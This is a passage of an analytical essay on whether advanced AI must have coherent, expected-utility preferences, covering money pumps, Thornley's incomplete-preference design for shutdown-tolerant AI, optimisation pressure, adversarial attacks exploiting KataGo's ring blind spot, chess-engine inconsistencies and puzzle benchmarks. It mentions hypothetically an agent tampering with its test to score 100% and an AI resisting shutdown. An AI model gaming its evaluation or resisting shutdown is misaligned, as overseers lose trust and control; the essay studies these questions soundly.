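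Thornley's main target was completeness. An agent can lack a preference between two things in two ways. If it is indifferent, any small improvement to one of them will make the agent prefer it. Someone indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer either pot if we add a dollar to it. If the agent has a preferential gap, it may still have no preference after a small improvement. In Thornley's example, a person has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still has none when we add a dollar to the egg.

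No utility function can represent her preferences. The egg alone and the egg with the dollar would both need the same utility as the album, and therefore the same utility as each other, but she prefers the egg with the dollar.

If we offer her both and she picks the egg arbitrarily, she has made a choice without acquiring a preference. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) reports that people have often defended completeness by arguing that a person must choose something, but it lists Savage and the game theorist Robert Aumann among those who denied that rationality requires completeness. Whether that argument works depends largely on what we mean by "preference". *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) notes that preferences understood as psychological attitudes are naturally incomplete, whereas preferences that we simply infer from choices are not.

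The money pump for completeness exploits the arbitrary choice. The woman owns the egg. A trader offers to swap it for the album, and she may accept, because she has no preference between them. He then offers to swap back if she pays him a dollar. She may accept this too, because a dollar is too little to make her prefer keeping the album. She now has the egg and one dollar less than she started with.

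But her preferences don't force her to accept both swaps. Thornley proposes that she never choose an option she considers worse than one she has already turned down. Once she has given up the egg, she will refuse to take it back at a cost of a dollar, and will keep the album. Under this rule, no money pump for completeness can leave her with less than she could have had.

The rule never makes an agent act against her preferences if her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee her choices and plan ahead. Suppose she turns down A and then has to choose between B and C. B is worse than A, so the rule tells her to take C, but she prefers B to C. By transitivity, C is also worse than A, so if she had known she would face this choice, she would have kept A. The rule does require her to remember what she has turned down, and two people with identical preferences may choose differently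 because they have different histories.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, agreed that completeness was a doubtful assumption but thought it misleading to say that there were no coherence theorems. He argued that every theorem has conditions and that an informal summary cannot list them all. He offered a small theorem about an agent that names a price for every move from one situation to another. If no series of moves can return the agent to where it started with less money, its preferences cannot be circular. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that it rules out only circular preferences, so an agent with gaps in its preferences can satisfy the condition and still not maximise expected utility.

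The first premise is therefore not true of every agent that does not maximise expected utility. The argument still applies to the traveller, because she has a definite preference at every step and those preferences form a circle.

### Would an agent fill the gaps in its preferences?

Another defence of completeness is that an agent with gaps in its preferences would want to remove them. John Wentworth argued in *Why Subagents?* that we could think of such an agent as a committee whose members can each veto a trade, and that nobody could exploit it. He later changed his mind and explained why with David Lorell in *Why Not Subagents?*

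Their example is a pair of friends, John and David, who share a pizza and change it for another only if both prefer the new one. They value three of the toppings as follows:

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni, so the pair has a preference gap between anchovy and each of the other two toppings.

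Before any offers arrive, the friends can sign a contract. John agrees to allow some moves from mushroom to anchovy, and David agrees to allow some from anchovy to pepperoni. They decide at random which concessions apply, and set the probabilities so that they end up with anchovy as often as before. Suppose they would otherwise finish with mushroom 30% of the time, anchovy 30% and pepperoni 40%. With the contract, those figures might become 20%, 30% and 50%. John's expected utility rises from 2.1 to 2.2 and David's from 2.0 to 2.1. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with gaps of this kind has a reason to modify itself until we can represent it as maximising expected utility.

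Wentworth and Lorell admit several problems. John and David look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. They must also agree about which offers are likely to come, or there may be no contract that both of them want. Another researcher objected that arranging contracts takes resources, and that bargainers with private information sometimes miss deals that would benefit everyone. Thornley replied that Wentworth and Lorell had considered only one way of choosing with incomplete preferences, a shortsighted veto, and that his own rule was different.

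*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) turns this reply into a set of theorems. It proves that an agent with gaps in its preferences, but no cycles, can avoid both forcing money pumps, where its preferences require it to accept a sure loss, and non-forcing ones, where they only permit the loss. This holds even under uncertainty. To avoid the pumps, the agent compares whole plans, rules out those it finds unacceptable, and picks any remaining plan that was not worse than another remaining plan at an earlier stage.

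Critics worry that such an agent would still end up behaving as if it had no gaps, because each arbitrary choice limits the next one. Petersen answers with the example of a mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict that it will get there, but that doesn't show that it preferred hay all along. He also proves that an agent that meets options it had never considered will always keep its gaps between some options. One critic replied that this only moves the problem to the start, when the agent picks its plan. The two sides seem to disagree about what counts as filling a gap, since Petersen looks at which plans the agent could have chosen and the critic looks at what it will do once it has chosen one.

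Gaps in an agent's preferences also cause trouble when outcomes are uncertain. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* discusses the usual way to model these gaps, in which an agent has several utility functions and prefers one option to another only if all of them rank it higher. Suppose a woman has one function that counts apples and another that counts oranges. She can have one apple and one orange for certain, or toss a coin for either three apples or three oranges. She prefers the coin toss because it gives her 1.5 apples and 1.5 oranges on average. Yet she does not prefer either possible result to having one of each. An agent with complete preferences never ends up in this position. In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson (2025) ask when an agent with incomplete preferences must prefer a gamble because it offers better chances.

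This debate matters in practice because some researchers want to build agents with gaps in their preferences. Thornley has proposed using these gaps to design an AI that will let people shut it down. If it has no preference between being switched off now and being switched off later, it may not be willing to give up anything to keep running. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that developers usually collect data on human preferences by forcing people to pick one of two answers even when they cannot compare them, which can make a fully rational person look less than rational. An AI with deliberate gaps might work to remove them if Wentworth and Lorell are right, but it has no need to if Petersen is right.

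### Would an advanced AI avoid exploitation?

The philosopher Adam Bales examined the whole argument in a paper published online in *Philosophical Studies* in 2023 and in a 2025 issue. He treats preferences as dispositions to choose, and on that reading he suspects the money pump for completeness works. He instead faults the first premise because nobody has produced a true money pump for continuity. Consider an AI that regards some disaster as infinitely bad. It will pay a penny to avoid a risk of that disaster, whether the risk is 10%, 1% or 0.0001%. The AI gets something it values each time, so it never suffers a certain loss, even if its spending seems excessive.

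Bales also rejects the second premise. He accepts that developers, under pressure from competition, and AI systems themselves will work hard to make AI more capable, and that this will probably make it harder to exploit. But he doubts that it will remove every weakness, because complete immunity may not be worth what it would take to achieve.

A weakness in an agent's preferences does no harm unless something takes advantage of it. Exploiters have to know about the weakness, want to use it, and be able to offer the right trades. They may also have easier methods. Swindlers usually lie to their victims, and successful investors usually know more than the people they trade with. An agent with perfectly coherent preferences can still fall for a lie, so its designers might protect it better by teaching it finance than by making its preferences coherent.

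Coherence also takes computation. An agent can compute less by using a cruder description of the world, which loses detail, or by approximating, which loses some coherence.

Self-improvement has a less obvious drawback. Suppose the Californian traveller is an AI that breaks the circle by designing a successor that prefers San Jose to Berkeley. The successor will pay to leave Berkeley for San Jose. The original AI prefers Berkeley to San Jose, so by the original AI's preferences, the successor is paying to make things worse. The same objection applies whichever preference the AI reverses. The AI may still decide that ending the circular trips matters more.

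Bales points out that some successful institutions are exploitable in principle. Suppose a company board has three members. Alice ranks three projects Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. By two votes to one, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. The board's preferences are circular even though each member's are transitive. Many company boards still decide by majority vote despite fierce competition between companies, so either the weakness seldom hurts them or majority voting has advantages that make up for it.

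Bales recognises that the comparison with boards is suggestive at best. A board meets a few times a year, and its members can notice that they keep returning to the same choices and stop. An adversary with a copy of an AI's code might test it on millions of offers until one worked, and Bales notes that access to source code could make some forms of exploitation more likely. An agent can also lose money without an adversary. The traveller will waste $150 by acting on her preferences, even if the taxi drivers know nothing about them.

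These points support a weaker premise, which Bales himself suggests, that the work that goes into an advanced AI will push it towards coherence, most of all in situations that it meets often and where a mistake could be serious. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also defends a pressure rather than a guarantee. An AI under this pressure might manage money almost perfectly and still have circular preferences about matters that nobody has tested.

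### What would coherence tell us?

Even if an advanced AI were coherent, we might learn very little from knowing that. Shah made this point by showing that any behaviour maximises some utility function. Given a complete description of what an agent would do after every possible history, we can assign a utility of 1 to each action it would take and 0 to every other action. The agent then maximises utility perfectly, whatever it does. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts that coherence is therefore consistent with any behaviour.

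Shah describes a robot that only twitches. Its behaviour maximises a utility function that gives 1 to each twitch it actually makes, even though it isn't trying to twitch as much as possible and won't resist if someone unplugs it. The Californian traveller can be coherent in the same way, since she may value being in San Francisco at ten o'clock, in San Jose at eleven and back in Berkeley at noon. A tourist might happily pay $150 for that trip.

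We can block this move by insisting that an agent's utilities depend only on the state of the world, not on how the agent reached it. The traveller's circuit is then pure waste. But this is an assumption about what the agent cares about, which the theorems do not make. It also excludes some reasonable preferences, such as wanting a promise kept. Bales similarly argues that to make useful predictions, we need to know something about the AI's goals, for example that it values every game of chess it wins, whenever and wherever it is played. Once we know the goal, we may be able to predict more from it than from the fact that the AI maximises expected utility.

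Some of Shah's critics thought he had misread the argument. On their reading, it shows that if an AI pursues goals competently, expected utility theory is the right way to model it, and it was never meant to show that an AI will have goals. Shah accepted the conditional claim, and he thought there were good reasons to expect AI with goals. But he complained that readers came away believing that mathematics alone had shown that advanced AI would be dangerous.

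In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez tried to rescue a connection between coherence and goals. He agreed that we can describe anything as maximising expected utility, but suggested that a system is goal-directed if treating it that way is the best way to predict it. For a robot that only twitches, a short program that prints "twitch" over and over predicts its behaviour perfectly. A program that modelled the world and worked out which action maximised the robot's strange utility function would be much longer and no more accurate. We could in principle calculate a chess program's next move by hand from its code, but it is usually much easier to ask what we would do if we wanted to win.

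Shah replied that the same argument would apply to a laptop. Many people without technical knowledge find it easiest to predict a laptop by imagining that it wants something, but they have no reason to fear that it will take over the world. Fernandez does offer a second test, the length of the shortest program that predicts the system, which depends much less on who is predicting. Another reader raised the more practical objection that we may have to work out how a new AI behaves before we can tell whether the description fits it, and by then we would already know whether it was likely to deceive us.

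A more recent critic argued that Shah's odd utility functions would not survive training. Developers often train an AI by scoring the results of its actions, and a system that kept spending resources only to end up where it started would score badly, even if we could describe it as valuing the process. A defender of Shah replied that this is a good reason to expect an AI to pursue results, but that the reason comes from how developers train AI, not from any theorem.

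## Would training and self-correction remove every mistake we can predict?

Developers keep changing an AI system until it stops producing results they dislike, and an advanced system might go on to correct itself. An optimisation pressure is any process of this kind that removes behaviour which scores badly. In *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, Arbital argues from such pressures to coherence:

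1. Incoherent beliefs or preferences lead to visible losses, such as the $150 that the Californian traveller spends on taxis to end up where she began.
2. Strong and general optimisation pressures remove behaviour when a clearly better alternative takes little computing to find.
3. If a mistake is simple enough for a person to foresee, an advanced agent can find it cheaply. If it is large enough for a person to care about, it does enough damage to be worth removing.
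4. So we should not expect to predict any large incoherence in an advanced agent, and we should reason about the agent as if it were coherent.

Nobody needs to know any theorems for this to work. The traveller may look at her bank balance and change her habits. If she is an AI, her programmers may object to the bill, or a training process that rewards her for the money she has left may favour versions of her that stay in Berkeley. In each case, correcting a particular waste of money also removes the circular preference.

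The conclusion is much weaker than a claim of perfect coherence, because the agent may still have any number of inconsistencies that no human can foresee. It also depends heavily on the claim that the agent can easily find any mistake that we can easily foresee. But someone who already knows where to look can predict a mistake with almost no effort, even if it took years to discover.

### Who would make the corrections?

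Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, expected AI systems to do much of this work themselves. He argued that a system with a goal will tend to study and improve its own workings, and that a self-improving system will then tend to clarify its goals and express them as a utility function. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, points out that the word can mislead, since most people file their tax returns to save themselves trouble, but we wouldn't say they have a drive to do it.

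Grace distinguishes three ways agents could become coherent. An agent may reform itself, the people or processes that produce it may reform it, or coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones. In her example, a software assistant buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It accepts an upgrade to $7 that adds morning classes, and then a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 for evenings only, when he could have kept the first membership for $5.

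An observer could insist that the assistant wanted exactly this series of deals, just as Shah's robot might want exactly its own twitches. Grace replies that it depends on what is going on inside the assistant. She compares two parked cars, one with a couple who are happy to sit there and one with a couple who cannot agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settle their argument. Similarly, if the assistant has a preference for saving money but keeps weighing it differently, it has a reason to change.

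Grace admits that nobody knows how strong these pressures are. People are still not coherent after hundreds of thousands of years, although she notes that computers have sometimes quickly matched what took evolution far longer.

The AI researcher David Krueger gave the name "convergent rationality" to the idea that AI systems become more rational as they become more capable, and he doubted the strong version of it. A program that learns to sort pictures into categories could score 100% by tampering with the test so that every picture belonged to the same category. A fully rational agent that cared only about its score would do this, but in Krueger's experience, ordinary learning programs don't, even when they can.

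He suspected that Omohundro's argument works only for a system that is already fairly rational. If so, self-improvement might make a system more and more rational without ever making it perfectly rational, just as repeatedly adding 1 to a number never makes it infinite. Developers can also build limits into a system, for example by giving it a goal that covers only its next decision.

One reply to Krueger describes an agent that is perfectly rational except that its makers gave it an unchangeable belief that 51 is prime (it is 3 × 17). If the agent designs a successor, it has no reason to build in the same belief, because it expects any good reasoner to work out that 51 is prime. The successor works out that 51 is not prime, so the error disappears without the first agent noticing. Limits on what an agent cares about may last longer, because an agent that cares only about the next hour has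 no reason to build a successor that cares about the hour after that.

*Agency and Coherence* quotes an exchange with the AI researcher Richard Ngo in which Yudkowsky described how many small corrections could make a whole agent coherent. Someone who does a long piece of arithmetic without a mistake ends with a true statement about numbers, even though she only has to make each line follow from the ones before it. Similarly, suppose an agent trades five apples for something, trades that for two oranges, and then trades the oranges for four apples, so it ends up one apple short. Training can remove this loss and many others like it. Yudkowsky thought that the agent's choices would then line up "like photons in a laser lasing", even though no part of the agent enforces coherence everywhere.

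*Agency and Coherence* adds that the pressure is weaker on an AI that trains alone, as most do, because it runs into traps only by chance. If it trained with other agents, they would look for its weaknesses and exploit them.

A reader of the essay worked out when a little incoherence might be an advantage. Suppose two agents race to finish a task. The coherent agent takes one second per step. The other takes 0.99 seconds but makes an incoherent choice on 1% of steps, and a single incoherent choice loses the race. Its chance of finishing *n* steps without one is 0.99ⁿ, which is above one half for up to 68 steps and below one half for longer tasks. If an incoherent choice only meant repeating the step, the two agents would take the same time on average, however long the task. So we should expect the pressure towards coherence to be strongest in long plans where mistakes are hard to undo.

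### Loopholes in the argument

Arbital acknowledges that some incoherences may do an agent no harm, so removing them would not be worth even a tiny amount of computing. We might be able to predict these, but we could not use them to make the agent waste anything it values. Bostrom points out that an agent that never expects to meet a clever bookmaker, or that refuses all bets, has little to gain from making its beliefs coherent, which is a reason to expect some incoherences to remain. Intelligence itself can also stop being useful enough to justify the resources it takes. For example, the sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

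It is also possible that a pressure strong enough to produce a very capable agent would always leave one kind of mistake uncorrected. For example, a training process that scored every answer separately would never directly penalise two answers for contradicting each other. Arbital adds that the mistake would last only if the agent's own attempts to improve itself also left it in place.

Developers might also get a powerful system by running known algorithms on enormous computers, and then prevent it from changing itself or building other agents. Such a system could be very capable even though nothing had refined its reasoning. Arbital's *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized* considers this outcome less likely, because it expects that creating a powerful agent will take a lot of optimisation and that the agent will then optimise itself.

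Yudkowsky gave a 75% probability that an agent powerful enough to affect humanity's survival will have undergone strong, general optimisation. Shah said that he would have given more than 95% on his own reading of the claim, but that he wasn't sure what "optimised" meant. Known algorithms, such as the standard method for finding the shortest route between two places, are already highly optimised.

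The 75% covers only one premise. If the rest of the argument had an 80% chance of holding for this kind of agent, the whole argument would give us only 60% confidence that the agent is coherent. Arbital also says that there may be a better decision theory nobody has discovered, and that an agent following it might look incoherent to us. It advises developers not to make a system's safety depend on the assumption that it will be coherent, unless they have further safeguards.

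### Can an AI foresee its own errors?

A reader of Arbital's page on efficiency offered a short proof that would close most of these loopholes. It makes two assumptions:

- An AI will not knowingly be biased, because it would correct any bias it knew about.
- A superintelligence is, by definition, better than people at predicting the errors that remain in its own predictions.

Suppose a person could predict some remaining error in a superintelligence's work. The superintelligence is better at this task, so it could predict the error too. It would then know about a bias and keep it, which contradicts the assumption that it corrects every bias it knows about. So no person can predict its errors, and it is efficient at every task.

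The proof wrongly assumes that whoever is better at predicting errors can predict every error that anyone else can. Suppose a superintelligence would make 1,000 errors if it never checked its work, but it foresees and corrects 950 of them. A person studying the same work would foresee only 100, so the superintelligence is far better at predicting errors. But if those 100 are a random sample of the 1,000, about five will be among the 50 that the superintelligence missed, so the person can predict errors that remain after it corrects itself.

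In practice, the 100 errors that the person foresees would not be a random sample. They would probably include the easiest ones to spot, which the superintelligence would also foresee, so it might foresee all 100. But the person may have seen something that the superintelligence has not, such as the results of testing a copy of it. We could make the proof work by assuming that a superintelligence foresees every error that any person foresees, but that assumption is so close to the conclusion that it needs its own argument.

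The assumption about bias is also more plausible for estimates than for choices, because an agent can adjust an estimate it knows is biased. An agent that knows it sometimes overlooks good moves in a game still doesn't know which move it is overlooking now.

### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

Go is a good test of these ideas because the best programs are far stronger than any human. Two players take turns placing stones on a board, and each tries to surround territory and capture the other's stones by enclosing them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program uses both to look ahead. Researchers measure this search in "visits", roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

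Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could get the output of the copy's network for any position, but could not inspect the network's internal settings. It played the copy repeatedly and learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo instead of imitating it. When it looked ahead, it used the copy's network to predict KataGo's replies.

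The first attacker was trained with 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without look-ahead. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the scoring rules favoured the attacker. The researchers then gave KataGo a rule against early passing, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

When the researchers repeated the training, they got an attacker with a different strategy. It leads KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. With 4,096 visits a move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, but the attacker beat it in 97.3% of 1,000 games. Even at ten million visits, which can take more than an hour a move on a powerful home computer, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo, and amateurs can beat the attacker at ordinary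 Go.

In most of the games it lost, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until late in the game, and often the estimate collapsed only one move before the capture. It misjudged the same positions that it misplayed, even though it is better than any human at judging almost every other position. The proof about remaining errors leaves out this possibility.

Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the research team, studied the attacker's games and learned to play the strategy without a computer's help. On a public server, he won more than 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo program that other people ran. He won even after giving it a nine-stone head start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Others have since used the ring strategy to beat several leading Go programs besides KataGo.

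A defender of Arbital's argument can reply that KataGo has no way to correct itself. Its network stays fixed during a game, and it cannot read a paper about its weaknesses. The argument implies that a mistake will disappear once someone who can remove it learns of it, and KataGo's developer was able to try.

### Attempts to remove the blind spot

David Wu, who develops KataGo, changed its training in December 2022 so that 0.08% of its practice games began with the ring strategy already under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games, even when KataGo used only 32 visits a move. But after further training against the new version, the attacker won 47% of its games at 4,096 visits.

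Wu, posting on a Go forum as lightvector in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, explained why progress was slow. The program had learned to recognise the danger shortly before the capture, but this knowledge would take several more versions to spread back to earlier positions. He thought the program was "probably still quite exploitable" by a careful opponent.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested Wu's defence and two others. In one, the researchers alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. In the other, they trained a new program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, and estimated that it played about as well as the best humans. They changed the network because KataGo's processes the board in small patches and combines the results, and Wu had suggested that it might have learned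 a rule for judging whether stones are safe that fails for large rings.

They then trained fresh attackers against each defended program. All of the attackers below used some version of the ring strategy:

| Defended program | Visits per move | Games the new attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
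| Program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. According to *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary from the research group FAR.AI, the attacker that won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version won only 27% when KataGo used 65,536 visits. Another attacker beat the program from the nine-round experiment in 81% of games at 512 visits but in only 4% at 4,096.

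Training against one version of the ring strategy often failed to protect the programs against the next, although people find the versions much alike and about equally easy to stop. Tseng and colleagues also found a new attack that doesn't involve rings, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot legally make the capture it needs. The attacker won 91% of its games against the December 2023 version of KataGo at 512 visits.

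Self-play looks like an example of a training pressure that overlooks one kind of mistake. A program that practises against itself rarely meets an opponent that plays badly overall but can exploit a ring. Tseng and colleagues ruled out the old type of network as the cause and considered self-play a likely explanation. According to Arbital, a later pressure should catch what an earlier one missed, but Wu's extra training had been running for about a year and a half when the May 2024 version lost.

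The difficulty of finding the mistake also counts against Arbital's third step. A beginner can understand the ring strategy once someone explains it, but enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited this weakness before their attacker found it. In the nine-round experiment, searching for new attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. A developer or an AI that wanted to remove every mistake of this type would have to keep searching without knowing how many mistakes were left.

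Tseng and colleagues did find it easy to defend against any single, unchanging attack. They suggested that a large enough collection of attacks, or a training method that pits a program against many different opponents, might remove the weakness. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test of two such training methods outside Go. Both made programs harder to exploit than ordinary training did, but a newly trained opponent still learned to beat every one of them more than half the time. Nobody seems to have published a new attack on KataGo or defence of it since 2024, so it is unclear how a current version would do.

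### Inconsistent chess programs

In chess, people usually cannot tell whether a superhuman program has judged a position correctly. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, looked instead for pairs of positions that must have the same value. For example, if a player has only one legal move, making it should not change the expected result. Rotating the board should not change it either, if there are no pawns and castling is impossible. The value should also stay about the same after the program plays the move it considers best.

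They ran these checks on Leela Chess Zero, which scores positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. One test used 400,000 positions, mostly from games between strong players. In about 0.03% of them, or roughly 120, the score changed by more than 0.5 after Leela's recommended move. Rotating or reflecting the position changed the score by that much in 0.09% of 200,000 artificial positions. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After Black played it, Leela put the chance at 0%, because White could now force checkmate.

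Leela could have avoided this blunder by evaluating the position after its chosen move once more before playing it. This check takes little computation for one move, but the program would have to run it on every move to catch a few rare mistakes. More search also reduces failures only gradually. When Fluri and colleagues had Leela examine eight times as many positions, failures fell by a factor of between 3 and 6.6. If this trend continued, cutting failures a thousandfold would take between 2,000 and 480,000 times as much search.

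A program that kept modifying positions to make Leela's scores disagree found up to nine times as many large discrepancies as random sampling did. Stockfish, another superhuman chess program, also failed each type of check on some positions. These results are from 2023, and current versions may have different failure rates.

The chess failures clearly violate consistency, but most don't show that the programs are inefficient relative to ordinary players. Someone who sees Leela give different scores to a position and its mirror image knows that at least one score is wrong. But she doesn't know which one, couldn't have predicted that this position would cause trouble, and still can't suggest a better move. Pelrine, by contrast, knew what mistake KataGo would make before the game began.

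## How well do language models solve logic puzzles now?

A language model will attempt any puzzle put into words, while a Go or chess program plays only one game. A language model's puzzle scores therefore show more directly than a game program's results how well it can follow unfamiliar logical rules. These scores have changed so fast since early 2025 that they mean little without their dates.

### Zebra puzzles

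In a zebra puzzle, the houses in a row differ in several attributes, such as the owner's name, drink and hobby. Each value belongs to exactly one house, and the solver uses a list of clues to work out which. Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025), in *ZebraLogic*, give a small example. Eric, Peter and Arnold live in three houses in a row. One drinks milk, one water and one tea, and their hobbies are photography, cooking and gardening. The clues are:

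- Arnold does not live in the first house.
- Eric drinks milk.
- The photographer does not live in the first house.
- The cook lives directly to the left of the milk drinker.
- Arnold drinks water.
- The milk drinker does not live in the second house.

The milk drinker has a neighbour on his left, so he can't live in the first house, and the last clue rules out the second. Eric, who drinks the milk, therefore lives in the third house, and the cook lives in the second. Arnold can't live in the first or third house, so he is the cook. That leaves Peter, who lives in the first house and drinks tea. The photographer doesn't live there, so Eric is the photographer and Peter is the gardener.

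We can arrange three names along three houses in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways, and the same is true of the drinks and the hobbies, so there are 6³ = 216 possible answers before we read the clues. In general, N houses with M attributes allow (N!)ᴹ arrangements, where N! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to N. Five houses with five attributes allow 120⁵, or about 25 billion, and six houses with six attributes allow about 1.4 × 10¹⁷. A good solver uses the clues to rule out many arrangements at once. In the example, placing the milk in the third house cuts the 216 arrangements to 72. Large puzzles usually need more deductions, and some of these start from a guess that the solver later has to take back.

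Lin and colleagues generated 1,000 puzzles with up to six houses and six attributes, and counted a puzzle as solved only if every entry was right. In February 2025, the best non-reasoning model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 36.2% of all the puzzles but only 2 of the 200 largest (1.0%), which have at least ten billion possible arrangements. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 solved 81.0% overall and 42.5% of the largest, although the researchers ran it three times and kept the best result.

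Bigger models did hardly any better on the largest puzzles, and repeated attempts helped only a little. GPT-4o solved 69.1% of all the puzzles but only 7.0% of the largest when it had 128 tries at each and got credit if any was right. Lin and colleagues called the drop in accuracy on larger puzzles the "curse of complexity" and thought it pointed to inherent limits in how models of that time reasoned.

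Newer models show no such limit on puzzles of this size. *HyperLogic* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on 200 of the puzzles. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved every one, and two Chinese models, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, solved 99.5% and 98.5%.

Some of this gain may come from training on zebra puzzles specifically, because developers can generate any number of them and check the answers automatically. Ali, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Novel Deductions*, trained small language models with a logic program that checked each reasoning step and rewarded those that were valid and new. This raised accuracy on ZebraLogic by up to 50 percentage points. If the developers of the leading models did something similar, those models might do much worse on kinds of puzzle they weren't trained on.

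### Apple's four puzzles

The Tower of Hanoi results that Marcus discussed come from *The Illusion of Thinking*, which Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published in June 2025. They tested models on four puzzles that they could make larger step by step:

- Tower of Hanoi, with a growing number of discs.
- Checker jumping, in which red and blue pieces on a single line have to change sides.
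- River crossing, in which actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless her own is there too.
- Blocks world, in which the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given order.

The researchers compared reasoning models with similar models that answered without reasoning first, and a program checked every move. The plain models did as well or better on the smallest puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones. Neither kind solved any puzzles beyond a certain size. As the reasoning models approached that size, they began to write less, even though they had room to write more.

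Critics replied that the test penalised models for running out of space to write the answer. Moving *n* discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so a tower of 8 needs 255 moves and a tower of 15 needs 32,767. If each move takes about ten tokens (words or parts of words) to write, the solution for 15 discs takes more than 300,000 tokens, and the Claude model in the test could write at most 64,000. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Alex Lawsen reported that models could solve the same tower by writing a short program that prints all the moves.

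Lawsen also pointed out that some of the river puzzles have no solution. If the boat holds three people, six or more pairs cannot get across, yet the Apple team counted every attempt at these puzzles as a failure.

Lawsen wrote his reply partly as a joke and later acknowledged mistakes in it, but he was right about the river puzzle, and we should ignore the river-crossing scores he disputed. The output limit can account for the failures on the tallest towers, but Claude also failed on puzzles whose solutions fit well within it. By the same estimate, eight discs take only about 2,550 tokens, and Claude almost never solved that puzzle. It also failed to get three pairs across the river, which takes 11 moves.

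### Direct answers and checked attempts

In March 2026, *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, 2026) showed how much a model gains if it can check its work. The benchmark used 300 puzzles of 20 varieties from a Japanese puzzle community, including sudoku and many puzzles in which the player shades cells or draws a loop. In one mode, the model receives the board as text and has to send back all its moves at once. In the other, it can make some moves, use a program to check whether the board breaks any rules, and then correct its moves or start again. The program reports which rule was broken, for example that two shaded cells are touching.

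On the same 84 puzzles, GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting solved 20.2% directly and 56.0% with checking. Claude Opus 4.6, which also reasoned before answering, improved only from 28.6% to 33.3%, a gain of four puzzles. Across all the models, a typical checked attempt took 17 minutes, and the longest took more than 14 hours.

When GPT-5.2 tried all 300 puzzles directly at the highest setting, it solved 27%, but 35% of its attempts ended in a timeout or another technical error before it replied. It therefore solved about 42% of the puzzles it answered, although the ones it never answered were probably harder than average.

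Waugh ran each test only once and had no human players for comparison. For 49% of the puzzles, no model found a solution in either mode. Even on the sudokus, no model solved more than 5 out of 15.

### April and October 2026

At first sight, *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (Davis, Haller and colleagues, 2026) reports an enormous improvement in six months on three kinds of puzzle. Sudoku-Extreme puzzles are very hard ordinary sudokus, with about 56 of the 81 cells blank. Snowflake puzzles are sudokus on a group of joined hexagons, using the digits 1 to 6. In Maze-Hard, the solver must find the shortest path, always at least 110 cells long, through a maze of 30 by 30 cells.

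In April, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GPT-5.4 each tried 200 puzzles of each kind and solved none. In October, three newer models tried 50 of each kind:

| Model | Sudoku-Extreme | Snowflake | Maze-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 100% | 26% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68% | 100% | 26% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 96% | 12% |

We cannot treat the difference as a measure of progress, because the conditions changed along with the models. The Snowflake puzzles in April came from an earlier generator, which used fewer layouts and sometimes filled in extra digits. In October the models ran at a high reasoning setting, with limits of 100,000 tokens and one hour. Davis and colleagues do not give these settings for April.

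It is also odd that all three models scored exactly zero on 600 puzzles. Claude Opus 4.6 had solved more than a quarter of Waugh's 84 puzzles directly when it could reason first. The models in the April test may have had too little room to reason, or they may have written their answers in a form that the scoring rejected. The October scores are better evidence on their own, but with only 50 puzzles, the gap between 54% and 68% could be due to chance.

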